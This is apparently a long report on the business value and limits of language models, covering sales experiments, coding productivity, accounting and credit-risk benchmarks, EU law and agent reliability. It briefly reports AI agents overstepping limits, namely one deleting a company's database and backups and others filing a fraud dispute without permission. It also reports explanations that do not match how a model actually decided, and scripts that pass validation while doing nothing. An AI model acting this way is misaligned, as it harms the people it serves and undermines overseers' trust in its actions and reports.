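Service staff would have achieved about three-quarters of the chatbot's 16.3% sales gain, so most of that gain comes from answering customers at all. The chatbot's seven-cent lead over staff could easily be chance. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two are comparable, but the data are consistent with the chatbot selling anywhere from about 6% less than staff to 14% more. Chatbot and staff together sold 11.5% more than staff alone, although this result is only marginally significant.

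Product descriptions follow the same pattern. Nearly half of the products that the retailer itself sells had little or no text, mainly because its Chinese suppliers put the information in pictures. In the English-language part of the experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, but by only 0.03% for products with longer descriptions.

The sellers who wrote the original advert titles had knowledge that the model lacked. One seller's title for a pair of sunglasses began "2024 New Arrival", followed by a string of search terms. The model's version was tidier but dropped the opening. Adverts with the model's titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks than those with the sellers' titles, and neither drop appears to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the drops to using a model that hadn't been adapted to advertising, though they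 also suspect that Google's system may rank AI-written titles lower.

Comparing customers within the chatbot and description experiments gives better evidence that the baseline matters than comparing all seven workflows, which differ in many other ways. It also gives a company an easy way to predict its own results, by looking at what people get now. An insurer whose website already explains its policies clearly will gain little from having a model rewrite them, but it may gain much more from translating replies for customers who now get them in a language they barely read.

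### Sales, profits and wrong answers

Fang and colleagues estimate that the applications are worth $4.63 to $5.18 in extra sales per customer per year. This estimate is generous. It includes the marketing messages, whose effect on sales could be chance, though it leaves out the advert titles. It also assumes that a typical customer uses the pre-sale chatbot every two months, and the chatbot contributes nearly a third of the total. More importantly, the estimate covers sales, not profit, because the researchers didn't know what the applications cost to build and run. A 2% gain in sales might or might not have covered those costs.

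The retailer's managers chose workflows that they expected to do well, which makes these seven a poor guide to the average business task. The experiments were also short. The five with detailed data lasted between one week and two months, except for the marketing messages, for which the researchers analysed a single day. Some customers may have responded to the novelty. One author worked for the retailer during the project and two were its consultants, though they reported the failed adverts along with the successes.

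Higher sales could also mean that the model talked customers into buying things they didn't want, though there is some evidence against this. Over the following year, customers who saw the model's product descriptions returned 3.9% fewer of their orders, and neither returns nor ratings got significantly worse in any of the four experiments with such data. But the retailer didn't share the chatbot's conversations, so nobody outside it knows how often the chatbot was wrong. Returns may not reveal these errors, because a customer who gets a false answer about delivery could keep the product and shop elsewhere next time.

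Newer models would probably write better advert titles. They can't do much for a product that already has a good description.

### Drafts for colleagues

Hardly anyone measures whether a memo was useful to its readers, whereas a retailer can count its sales. Early research measured the writers instead. The best-known example is Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment on professional writing. Fang and colleagues list it among the studies that measured time saved or tasks completed and found the largest gains among less-skilled workers. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, and it does not show what happens after the text is sent.

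People usually complain that AI-written office documents look finished but contain very little. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford University call such documents "workslop". In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% had come across workslop in the previous month, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reports that respondents estimated it made up 15.4% of the work content they received and that each incident took them nearly two hours. About half thought less of the colleagues who sent it.

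The survey's best-known figure is that workslop costs $186 per employee per month. Fortune also gives a cost of just over $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people, but $186 a month for each of them would come to $22 million. The two figures are consistent if the $186 applies only to the 40% or so of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average about $75 a month across all employees.

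Even that is uncertain, because respondents had to guess which documents came from a model and how much time they had lost, and the survey had no baseline for the time people lost to bad memos before 2023. BetterUp is a leadership coaching company, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes, so it has an interest in the problem being large. The survey is decent evidence that the problem is common and annoys people, but poor evidence of how much time they lose to it.

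The survey's explanation of how workslop wastes time is more convincing than its figures. The researchers, quoted by Gizmodo, say that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". In the cost equation, the writer saves H, but each reader incurs V. Suppose a manager saves half an hour by having a model turn five notes into a three-page memo, and ten colleagues each spend five extra minutes looking for the five points. The company has lost 20 minutes and would have done better if the manager had just sent the notes, but the manager notices only the half-hour saved.

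*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, published by the University of Melbourne, reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without checking it, though they may have done so once or every day. The article also describes how Deloitte Australia had to apologise for AI-generated errors in a report that cost the Australian government A$440,000.

Better models still fall short on demanding documents. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% against the standard that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that newer models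 didn't meet the standard either. Someone still has to find what is missing from the model's work, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of the work.

Language models are a good choice for drafting when the writer already knows what the text should say and can check it at a glance. A letter confirming that a claim has arrived is much easier to draft this way than a research article. Models are a bad choice when the writer hasn't decided what to say, because they will still produce pages of confident-sounding text.

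### Why code is easier to check

Programming meets the criterion of being easy to check unusually well, because a computer can test code automatically, which it can't do for a memo. Programmers write tests, which are small programs that feed the code an input and compare its output with the right answer. For example, if an insurer's policy has an excess of $200, the first part of a loss that the customer pays, a test can confirm that a loss of $1,450 produces a payment of $1,250. Once programmers have written a few thousand tests, software can run them all after every change, often within minutes. An agent can also run the tests itself, read the failures and revise the code before a person looks at it.

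Mistakes in code can often be undone too, because programmers keep every earlier version. But restoring an earlier version doesn't recover money that the software has already paid out.

Tests, like the automatic checkers for summaries, only cover the errors somebody thought of. If nobody wrote a test for losses below the excess, the code could calculate a payment of minus $50 on a loss of $150 and still pass every test. A model that misunderstands the policy and writes both the code and the tests will probably make the same mistake in each. Software companies therefore also have a second programmer review each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code.

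### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

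The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like that can lead people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

It is harder to say how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and the keenest were already more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising as they used AI more, reaching roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026 and might come from better models or from something unrelated to AI, so the true effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier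 level. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise. This is good news, but developers can only revert faults that someone notices, and people were checking less. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of changes. In the cost equation, the company kept V down by having people check less, and nobody measured how the catch rate changed. The study had no data on bugs that customers ran into or on system failures.

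Other data on those problems look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the developers' output. Both sets of results could be right, since a company can fix a bug with a new change without reverting the old one. The Faros figures don't come from an experiment, though, so AI may not be the only cause.

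### Experiments that found slower work

The best-known evidence against these tools comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

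That last result is a good reason to distrust any company that measures its gains by asking developers how much faster they feel. The slowdown is less general than is often assumed. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, the developers knew their code extremely well, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, found that Google engineers completed a single set task about 21% faster with AI, though again with a wide confidence interval.

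The age of the code may explain part of the disagreement. At the company that doubled its output, starting to use AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. Still, the pattern fits the slowdown on long-established projects.

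METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part again and were an estimated 18% faster with AI, while 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The estimate for the original group went from 19% slower to 18% faster, so *Vibe Coding* is wrong to describe it as essentially unchanged.

Even these estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so those with the most to gain from AI tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up, but thinks they were probably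 gaining more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared two models with each other rather than AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, because both groups had AI, but it suggests that figures from early 2025 are a bad guide to what developers can do with current models.

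An insurer with a 15-year-old claims system shouldn't expect a model, however good, to double its programmers' output. It could start with newer software, and have its programmers write tests for the old system before they let a model change it. It also needs to decide early which changes a person must always read, such as anything that affects how much a customer gets paid, because the review queue will grow faster than the number of reviewers.

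## Calculations, fixed rules and decisions about people

A language model working alone is a bad choice for exact calculations, numerical predictions from company tables, and decisions that seriously affect individuals. Ordinary software calculates more cheaply and gives the same answer every time. Conventional statistical models usually make better predictions from tables. A person who loses a job or is refused a loan needs someone who can explain the decision and change it, and the law often requires the company to provide such a person.

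### Exact calculations

Suppose the insurer pays 800 employees monthly, which makes 9,600 payslips a year. A model that got 99.9% of them right would still get about ten wrong, and finding those ten would mean recalculating every payslip. Payroll software does the whole job for almost nothing. The same is true of software for calculating sales tax, matching bank payments to ledger entries, and applying eligibility rules such as a minimum length of service.

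People still try to use language models for calculations. In *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?*, Gould recalls that someone at a conference asked him how to put a company's entire general ledger into a language model. He argues that most accounting is "calculator work", which needs certainty.

Software can also apply a wrong rule to every case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, claimed unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients because it spread their annual income evenly across the year instead of using what they earned each fortnight. But once somebody finds a faulty rule, they can correct it in one place and recalculate every affected case, whereas a language model's mistakes are scattered and staff have to find them one by one.

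### The "overstretching" argument

Singh and colleagues, whose proof about identical letters came up earlier, make a broader argument against giving this kind of work to language models. Singh and colleagues rely on four premises:

1. Many business tasks depend on facts that the input doesn't contain.
2. Many also require someone to follow explicit rules exactly, and a company can't count on a model of limited size to do that. A plausible answer isn't the same as a correct calculation.
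3. If a model only extracts facts from text, while a database supplies the other facts and a program applies the rules, the result is wrong only when the extraction is wrong.
4. Once the database and the program have done their part, the remaining work is mostly reading. A small, cheap model can do that, so a large one adds cost and little else.

They conclude that the models should be small and specialised, and that a fixed workflow should determine when to call one, instead of a model running the workflow.

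The third premise is the most useful to a business, though it assumes complete records and correct rules. The second is weaker than it looks, because its formal version assumes that a program can compute some task that a small model can't, which is most of what needed proving. The main proofs also compare the combined system with a small model that can't look anything up, and most companies wouldn't use a model that way in 2026.

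A model can call a calculator, or write and run code, so that ordinary software does the arithmetic. This mostly solves the problem of inexact sums, but Singh and colleagues argue that the model still chooses the facts and the operations every time. They also oppose giving coding agents full permissions in automated systems, and cite a case in which an agent deleted a company's entire database and its backups.

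If a model writes new code for every payslip, some versions may start overtime at 40 hours and others only after 40. But if it writes the code once, and programmers test it before the company uses it for everyone, the result is ordinary software that a model helped to write. Singh and colleagues recommend something close to this, with large models drafting rules and tests for experts to approve.

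The paper also calculates how many items the combined system must process to recover its extra building cost, by dividing that cost by the savings per item, including the cost of avoided errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system costs $30,000 more to build, saves 10 cents per invoice in running costs and lowers the error rate by half a percentage point. If an error costs $50, the system saves 35 cents per invoice and breaks even after about 86,000 invoices. If an error costs $500, it saves $2.60 per invoice and breaks even after about 11,500. Singh and colleagues accept that a language model alone is enough for low volumes, exploratory work and open-ended writing.

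Coding agents make ordinary software cheaper to build, and it then takes fewer invoices to break even. So as models get better at programming, it makes sense to give more tasks to ordinary software.

### Processing an invoice

Suppose the plumber who repaired the burst pipe bills the insurer for six hours at $95, $212.40 in parts and 10% tax. A combined system could work like this:

1. The model reads the invoice and fills in fields for the supplier, claim number, invoice number, hours, rate, parts, tax and stated total.
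2. Software calculates the total, which is $860.64, and compares it with the stated one.
3. Software checks that the supplier is on the approved list, that the claim is open and that the insurer hasn't already paid this invoice.
4. A rule approves the payment if everything matches and the total is below $1,000. A person deals with the rest.

The calculation also catches many reading errors. If the model reads the parts as $221.40, the total comes to $870.54, which doesn't match, so the invoice goes to a person. The calculation can't catch a misread claim number that belongs to another open claim, so the software should also compare the customer's address. The money should go to the bank account in the insurer's own supplier records, because fraudsters send genuine-looking invoices with new account details.

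*FinBalance* (2026), a test on synthetic accounting documents, suggests caution about returning a mismatch to the model for another try. When ordinary ledger software reported balance-sheet differences to the models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents, perhaps because they focused on making the numbers agree. An insurer wants to know that an invoice is inconsistent, so a person should see the mismatch before a model tries to resolve it.

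### Tests on bookkeeping

Current models make few arithmetic mistakes in bookkeeping, but they often record the right amount in the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested whether 12 models could reproduce the ledger entries that seven real organisations had recorded for 118 cryptocurrency transactions. The models could run commands on a computer. In the best of each model's three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time, but the account that mattered most was right only 56.3% of the time. The models had a median of 569 accounts to choose from, and the right one could depend on which internal trading strategy a payment belonged to.

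Some of those errors may be defensible, because only the organisation's own treatment counts as correct in the test. The researchers also work at Entendre Finance, an accounting firm, and cryptocurrency is an unusual area of bookkeeping.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary work, such as reconciling accounts and posting bills at month end. It gave nine models 160 tasks involving ten invented companies, along with spreadsheets, accounting software and the ability to run code. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. That last figure matters most to a finance department, which closes the books every month and can't choose the best of eight versions without knowing the answer.

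The researchers also classified 74 failures by the three best models. Most were reasoning errors, and none came from misusing the tools. In one, which a calculator wouldn't have prevented, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

These scores understate how well models do routine bookkeeping, because the researchers favored tasks that earlier models did badly on. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists a higher top score of 71.5% in November 2026, but it isn't comparable with the earlier score because the set of 100 tasks was revised. Mercor, the company behind the test, still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books.

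### Predictions from company tables

To predict which borrowers will default, which payments are fraudulent and how much customers will buy, companies usually use statistical models trained on their own records. Logistic regression weighs a list of factors, while random forests and boosted trees combine the results of many small decision trees. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), boosted trees are often the strongest benchmark for credit risk, and logistic models remain an important reference for regulators.

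Language models do much worse when they have to predict directly from a table. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables with some rows labeled and asked it to label the rest without tools. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common label and 1 means matching the best conventional method, the model averaged about 0.42 on 11 data sets.

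The researchers traced the problem to the number of columns. When they mixed the same data into more columns, Claude got worse, while the conventional methods stayed level or improved. With 16 or more columns, Claude usually did no better than guessing. It could read the tables, since it could copy the answer from a column that contained it, even among 60 others. Rounding the numbers didn't help, and neither did asking for fewer labels at a time.

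Tables can also be too large for Claude. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 customers and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than Claude accepts at once, and cost about $80 per attempt. Garnelo works at Fundamental, which develops a rival type of model for tables, but the methods that beat Claude here were standard and free for anyone to use.

In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on records of credit card customers. With its extended reasoning switched off, they showed it 12 past customers and asked it to assess 2,000 new ones. Claude ranked a customer who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 72% of the time, compared with 79% for a random forest trained on 24,000 customers. The random forest had far more data, but lenders use such methods in large part because they can learn cheaply from every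 past customer.

Claude caught 47% of the defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%, and the paper presents this as a strength. But Claude also flagged about 20% of customers, compared with the forest's 12%. A lender can adjust the forest to catch more defaulters. When the researchers repeated defaulters in its training data, the forest caught 56% of defaulters, though on a larger test set. Giving Claude the forest's score raised Claude's ranking accuracy to 78%, while giving the forest Claude's answers made no detectable difference. On this evidence, a lender that paid for a language model would get roughly the same ranking the forest already provides.

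The result could change if the language model had information that the table lacks. It could read customers' letters and record, for example, whether someone mentions losing a job, and the statistical model could use that as another column. The same approach might help a program that forecasts demand from years of sales, because those figures don't show that a large customer has just written to cancel.

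The evidence on fraud is more mixed. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging payments directly caught 21.6 percentage points less of the fraud than boosted trees. But *SR-Fraud* also describes a larger system that turned lessons from past mistakes into rules and checked each rule against known outcomes before using it. That system caught 8.1 percentage points more of the fraud than regularly retrained trees with about the same precision, although it seems to have blocked slightly more payments. Showing a model similar past cases also closes much of the gap with boosted trees, according to *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025). *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) describes a cautious approach that adds rules from a language model to an existing fraud detector. These rules can raise an alert but never block a payment on their own.

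A language model can also do the statistician's job of building conventional models. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), a coding agent with six hours to train and combine such models did better than individually tuned boosted trees. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), which covers 45 data sets, also supports using agents to improve specialised models rather than replace them. This could help a company with no data scientist, but someone who knows the data still has to check the columns. For example, a column that counts debt-collection letters will predict default almost perfectly in the old records but be useless for new applicants, who haven't received any yet.

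### Legal limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let people reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

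Article 22 of the GDPR covers every kind of automation, so a company can't avoid it by replacing a language model with a fixed rule. Having a person sign off on each decision isn't enough either, because European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change it. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

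This law may change. The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final law were still to come. Until those negotiations finish, companies have to follow the existing article.

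The EU AI Act adds duties for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. These include hiring, promotion and dismissal, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. The list doesn't include home insurance claims, so the duties probably don't apply to the insurer's claims assistant, but they do apply to a tool that ranks the insurer's job applicants.

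The high-risk rules for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many guides still give the earlier date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The change took effect on 27 July, and The National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a general pause. Systems already on the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

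Once the rules apply, an employer using a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell workers and job applicants that it is using the system

Suppliers have heavier duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation. A company can take on these duties by accident. If it uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, a use the supplier never intended, the Act may treat the company as the supplier of a high-risk system.

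### Bias and reviewers who agree too easily

A language model can favour some applicants without being told to. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the models tended to score women higher and Black men lower, which would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Human recruiters discriminate too, but when many employers use the same model, the same applicants can lose out at all of them.

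Removing names doesn't solve this, because schools, career breaks and addresses can reveal some of the same information. The credit card data that Datta and Prahallad used include sex, age and marital status. These are useful for comparing methods, but a real lender could get into legal trouble for using them.

Human reviewers often don't correct a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. They weren't filling a real vacancy, so a careful recruiter might do better, though perhaps not when busy with 300 applications.

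Asking the model to explain its decisions is a poor safeguard. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 20 simple prediction tasks and asked for the rule it had used in each. On 14 of them, the rule it gave did not match the data, although on four of those 14 its predictions were still mostly right. A rejected applicant could therefore receive a clear, sensible explanation that has little to do with why the model scored them low.

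Reviewers should read the application and record their own view before they see the model's recommendation. This gives up most of the time saved, which is a good reason to use the model for a different part of hiring, such as answering applicants' questions or arranging interviews. If the employer still uses the model to rank applicants, it should track how often reviewers overrule the ranking. A rate near zero may mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers are approving its recommendations without checking them. The employer should plant some bad recommendations to find out which.

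### What better models can fix

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in 2025 for public bodies, advises against leaving significant decisions about people to AI alone. It also warns against relying on generative AI by itself where a task needs high accuracy, a full explanation of each result or a very fast response. Companies don't have to follow this advice, but it is sensible for them too. Some of these limits, but not all, will probably disappear as models improve.

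Models' accounting judgement is likely to improve. In July's bookkeeping test, the weakest model met 24.4% of the criteria and the strongest 56.4%, so the quality of the model matters. Direct prediction from tables may improve too, and Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim that their result will hold for future models. A newer model with tools can train a boosted tree instead of predicting directly.

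The results of the cryptocurrency test are less encouraging. The most expensive of the 12 models cost about 24 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, yet the average scores of all 12 were within six points of each other. Khattab and colleagues say the models had enough evidence to work out each entry. Even so, when cheap and expensive models do about equally well, the company may not have written down its own conventions. A list of which payments go to which account might help more than a newer model.

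Payroll software already calculates pay correctly, so even a perfect language model could only match it, at a higher price. By contrast, nobody can know in advance whether a customer will default. Past payments don't show, for example, that the customer's employer will close next spring. Because of this uncertainty, even the best possible model will refuse some people who would have repaid.

Article 22 applies however accurate the system is. A lender whose model is right 99.9% of the time must still give a refused applicant access to someone who can overturn the refusal.

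## Multi-step work by AI agents in company systems

An AI agent changes company records as it works, and other software reacts to those changes. Suppose the insurer's agent sets the claim for the collapsed ceiling to "accepted" because it needs a form that only appears on accepted claims. The claims system may then email the customer and book a builder, and setting the claim back to "open" won't undo either.

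Agents also run into rules that nobody told them about, and an early mistake can spoil all their later work. An agent that handles each step well can therefore still be bad at the whole job.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step spoils the result, it gets a job of n steps right with probability p^n:

| Right at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
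|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

Mistakes are not entirely independent, and agents sometimes correct them, although the formula assumes otherwise. An agent that misreads a policy tends to make several related mistakes on one claim and none on the next, so more claims are free of mistakes than the formula predicts. An agent may also notice that it opened a file with the wrong name and search again. The table is a good reason to keep jobs short, but it is a poor forecast of how any particular agent will perform.

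Checks between steps make an agent much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and software catches 70% of its errors. If the agent retries each caught error once, with the same chance of success, its chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right rises from 36% to about 71%.

Retries can also do damage. If the agent requests a payment and the bank's system times out after making it, the agent sees a failure, tries again and pays the customer twice. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and refusing duplicates.

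### Rules the agent can't see

Large companies' systems contain more automatic rules than any one employee knows. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and user accounts. Their version had over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows (automatic sequences that start when a record changes).

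In one example, an agent has to give an employee two more devices, and the employee has sufficient security clearance for both. But a hidden rule lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three devices. The first assignment takes the employee over that limit, so their clearance drops. The system then takes away devices that require a higher clearance, and the second assignment is no longer allowed. The agent sees only that its requests succeeded.

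The researchers gave four models 50 jobs, averaging 13 steps each. The instructions included the constraints the agents had to respect, but not the automatic rules that could lead to a violation. In a second version, the agents also saw a log of every database change after each action.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it without a violation | Without a violation, with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
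| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Most of the apparent successes broke a constraint. Giving the models a log of table changes helped all of them, but it raised the cost per job for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $1.79 to $3.60. Logs can also be very long. In one example, a single operation led to 88 recorded changes in four tables. Even with the log, the best model failed 70% of the time, so missing information was only part of the problem.

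The models tested are from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. With 50 jobs, 2% is a single success, so the models' ranking means little. The researchers also designed the jobs as traps and didn't test any people on them. A new employee might well fall into the same traps, but would probably remember the clearance rule after the first complaint.

The study is most useful as a warning about what to monitor. An agent's own report, or a list of its requests and the replies, can look perfect even when the agent broke a rule during the job. The insurer should compare the records before and after each test job and investigate every unexpected change.

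### Automation that runs but does the wrong thing

A company can avoid some of this by having a model write an automation script for a person to review. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) tested this at IBM with 29 real requests, such as finding and closing security gaps in cloud systems. The researchers ran each request eight times with every combination of six models and two designs, for 2,784 runs.

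In the original design, the model wrote the whole script at once. Depending on the model, between 31.5% and 82.8% of runs produced a script that had the right format, passed automatic validation and displayed correctly. In the redesigned version, the model wrote the variables first, then the main steps, then the steps inside loops and conditions. That share rose to between 74.1% and 97.8%, at an average cost of $0.008 to $0.20 per script.

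Structural success doesn't measure whether the script does what the user asked. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the valid scripts on this, and the best model satisfied 16 of the 29 requests (55.2%). The model with the 97.8% structural score satisfied two. It had often written only a comment that the necessary actions weren't available, which counts as a valid script.

The most expensive model cost about eight times as much per script as the best one and satisfied fewer requests. All six models were fairly old or small, and no person confirmed the judge's verdicts, so the 55.2% isn't a good estimate of what current models can do. But any company that counts a script as a success because it runs without an error message could make the same mistake.

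Building a complete customer-service agent is a harder version of this job. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the kinds of records a business has, including handbooks, old chats and spreadsheets, and a simulated client who knew things that nobody had written down. The best setup, which used Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of test conversations, whereas agents designed by experts passed 82.2%. The coding agents searched the records by keyword instead of reading them, asked the client almost nothing and wrote tests that missed the same problems as their designs. The models in the expert-designed agents could evidently do the work once somebody had found out the rules.

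### Succeeding every time

An agent that gets a job right 90% of the time gets it right eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). That matters to an insurer that handles the same kind of claim every day. Some developers instead report how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, which gives a much higher figure. An agent with a 50% success rate has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight.

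Measuring repeated success also distinguishes between agents with the same average. If an agent always gets nine types of claim right and always fails on the tenth, its average is 90%, and so is its rate of succeeding eight times in a row on the same claim. The insurer can use this agent by sending the tenth type to a claims handler. An agent that fails at random on a tenth of all claims has the same average but a lower rate of repeated success, and the insurer can't tell in advance which claims to send to a handler.

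The best-known tests of multi-step work by agents are the τ-bench family from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and changes records, and has to follow a company's policies. It passes if the database ends up in the right state. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best models routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks.

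*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a harder set of 97 banking tasks. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 of 698 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The last column of the table shows what the chance of four successes in a row would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | One attempt | Four out of four | Four out of four if tasks were equally hard |
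|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (a few months later) | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (December 2026) | 51.3% | Not published | 7% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded on four consecutive attempts at ten times the rate predicted in the last column, so it must be dependable on some tasks and almost always fail on others. This is useful to a company that can find out which tasks it does dependably.

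The newest score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two other models in the ranking are within a point of Qwen3.8 Max. The benchmark's setup may differ from Sierra's, so the three rows are only roughly comparable. If failures cluster as they did for GPT-5.5, the missing figure might be around 30%, but that is a guess.

In March, the best model passed only 39.7% of tasks even when given every document it needed, so finding the right documents wasn't the main obstacle at that point. Sierra also describes agents that did everything the customer wanted and then took an extra, helpful step without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. This is more serious than a chatbot giving too much advice, because the agent has actually opened a fraud case.

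In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. One component of that measure is outcome consistency, which is 1 if an agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it has an even chance of succeeding at every task. A buyer who compares only accuracy could miss a large difference in consistency. On the *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page of Princeton's HAL, one agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and a consistency of 0.77, while another has 78.5% and 0.50.

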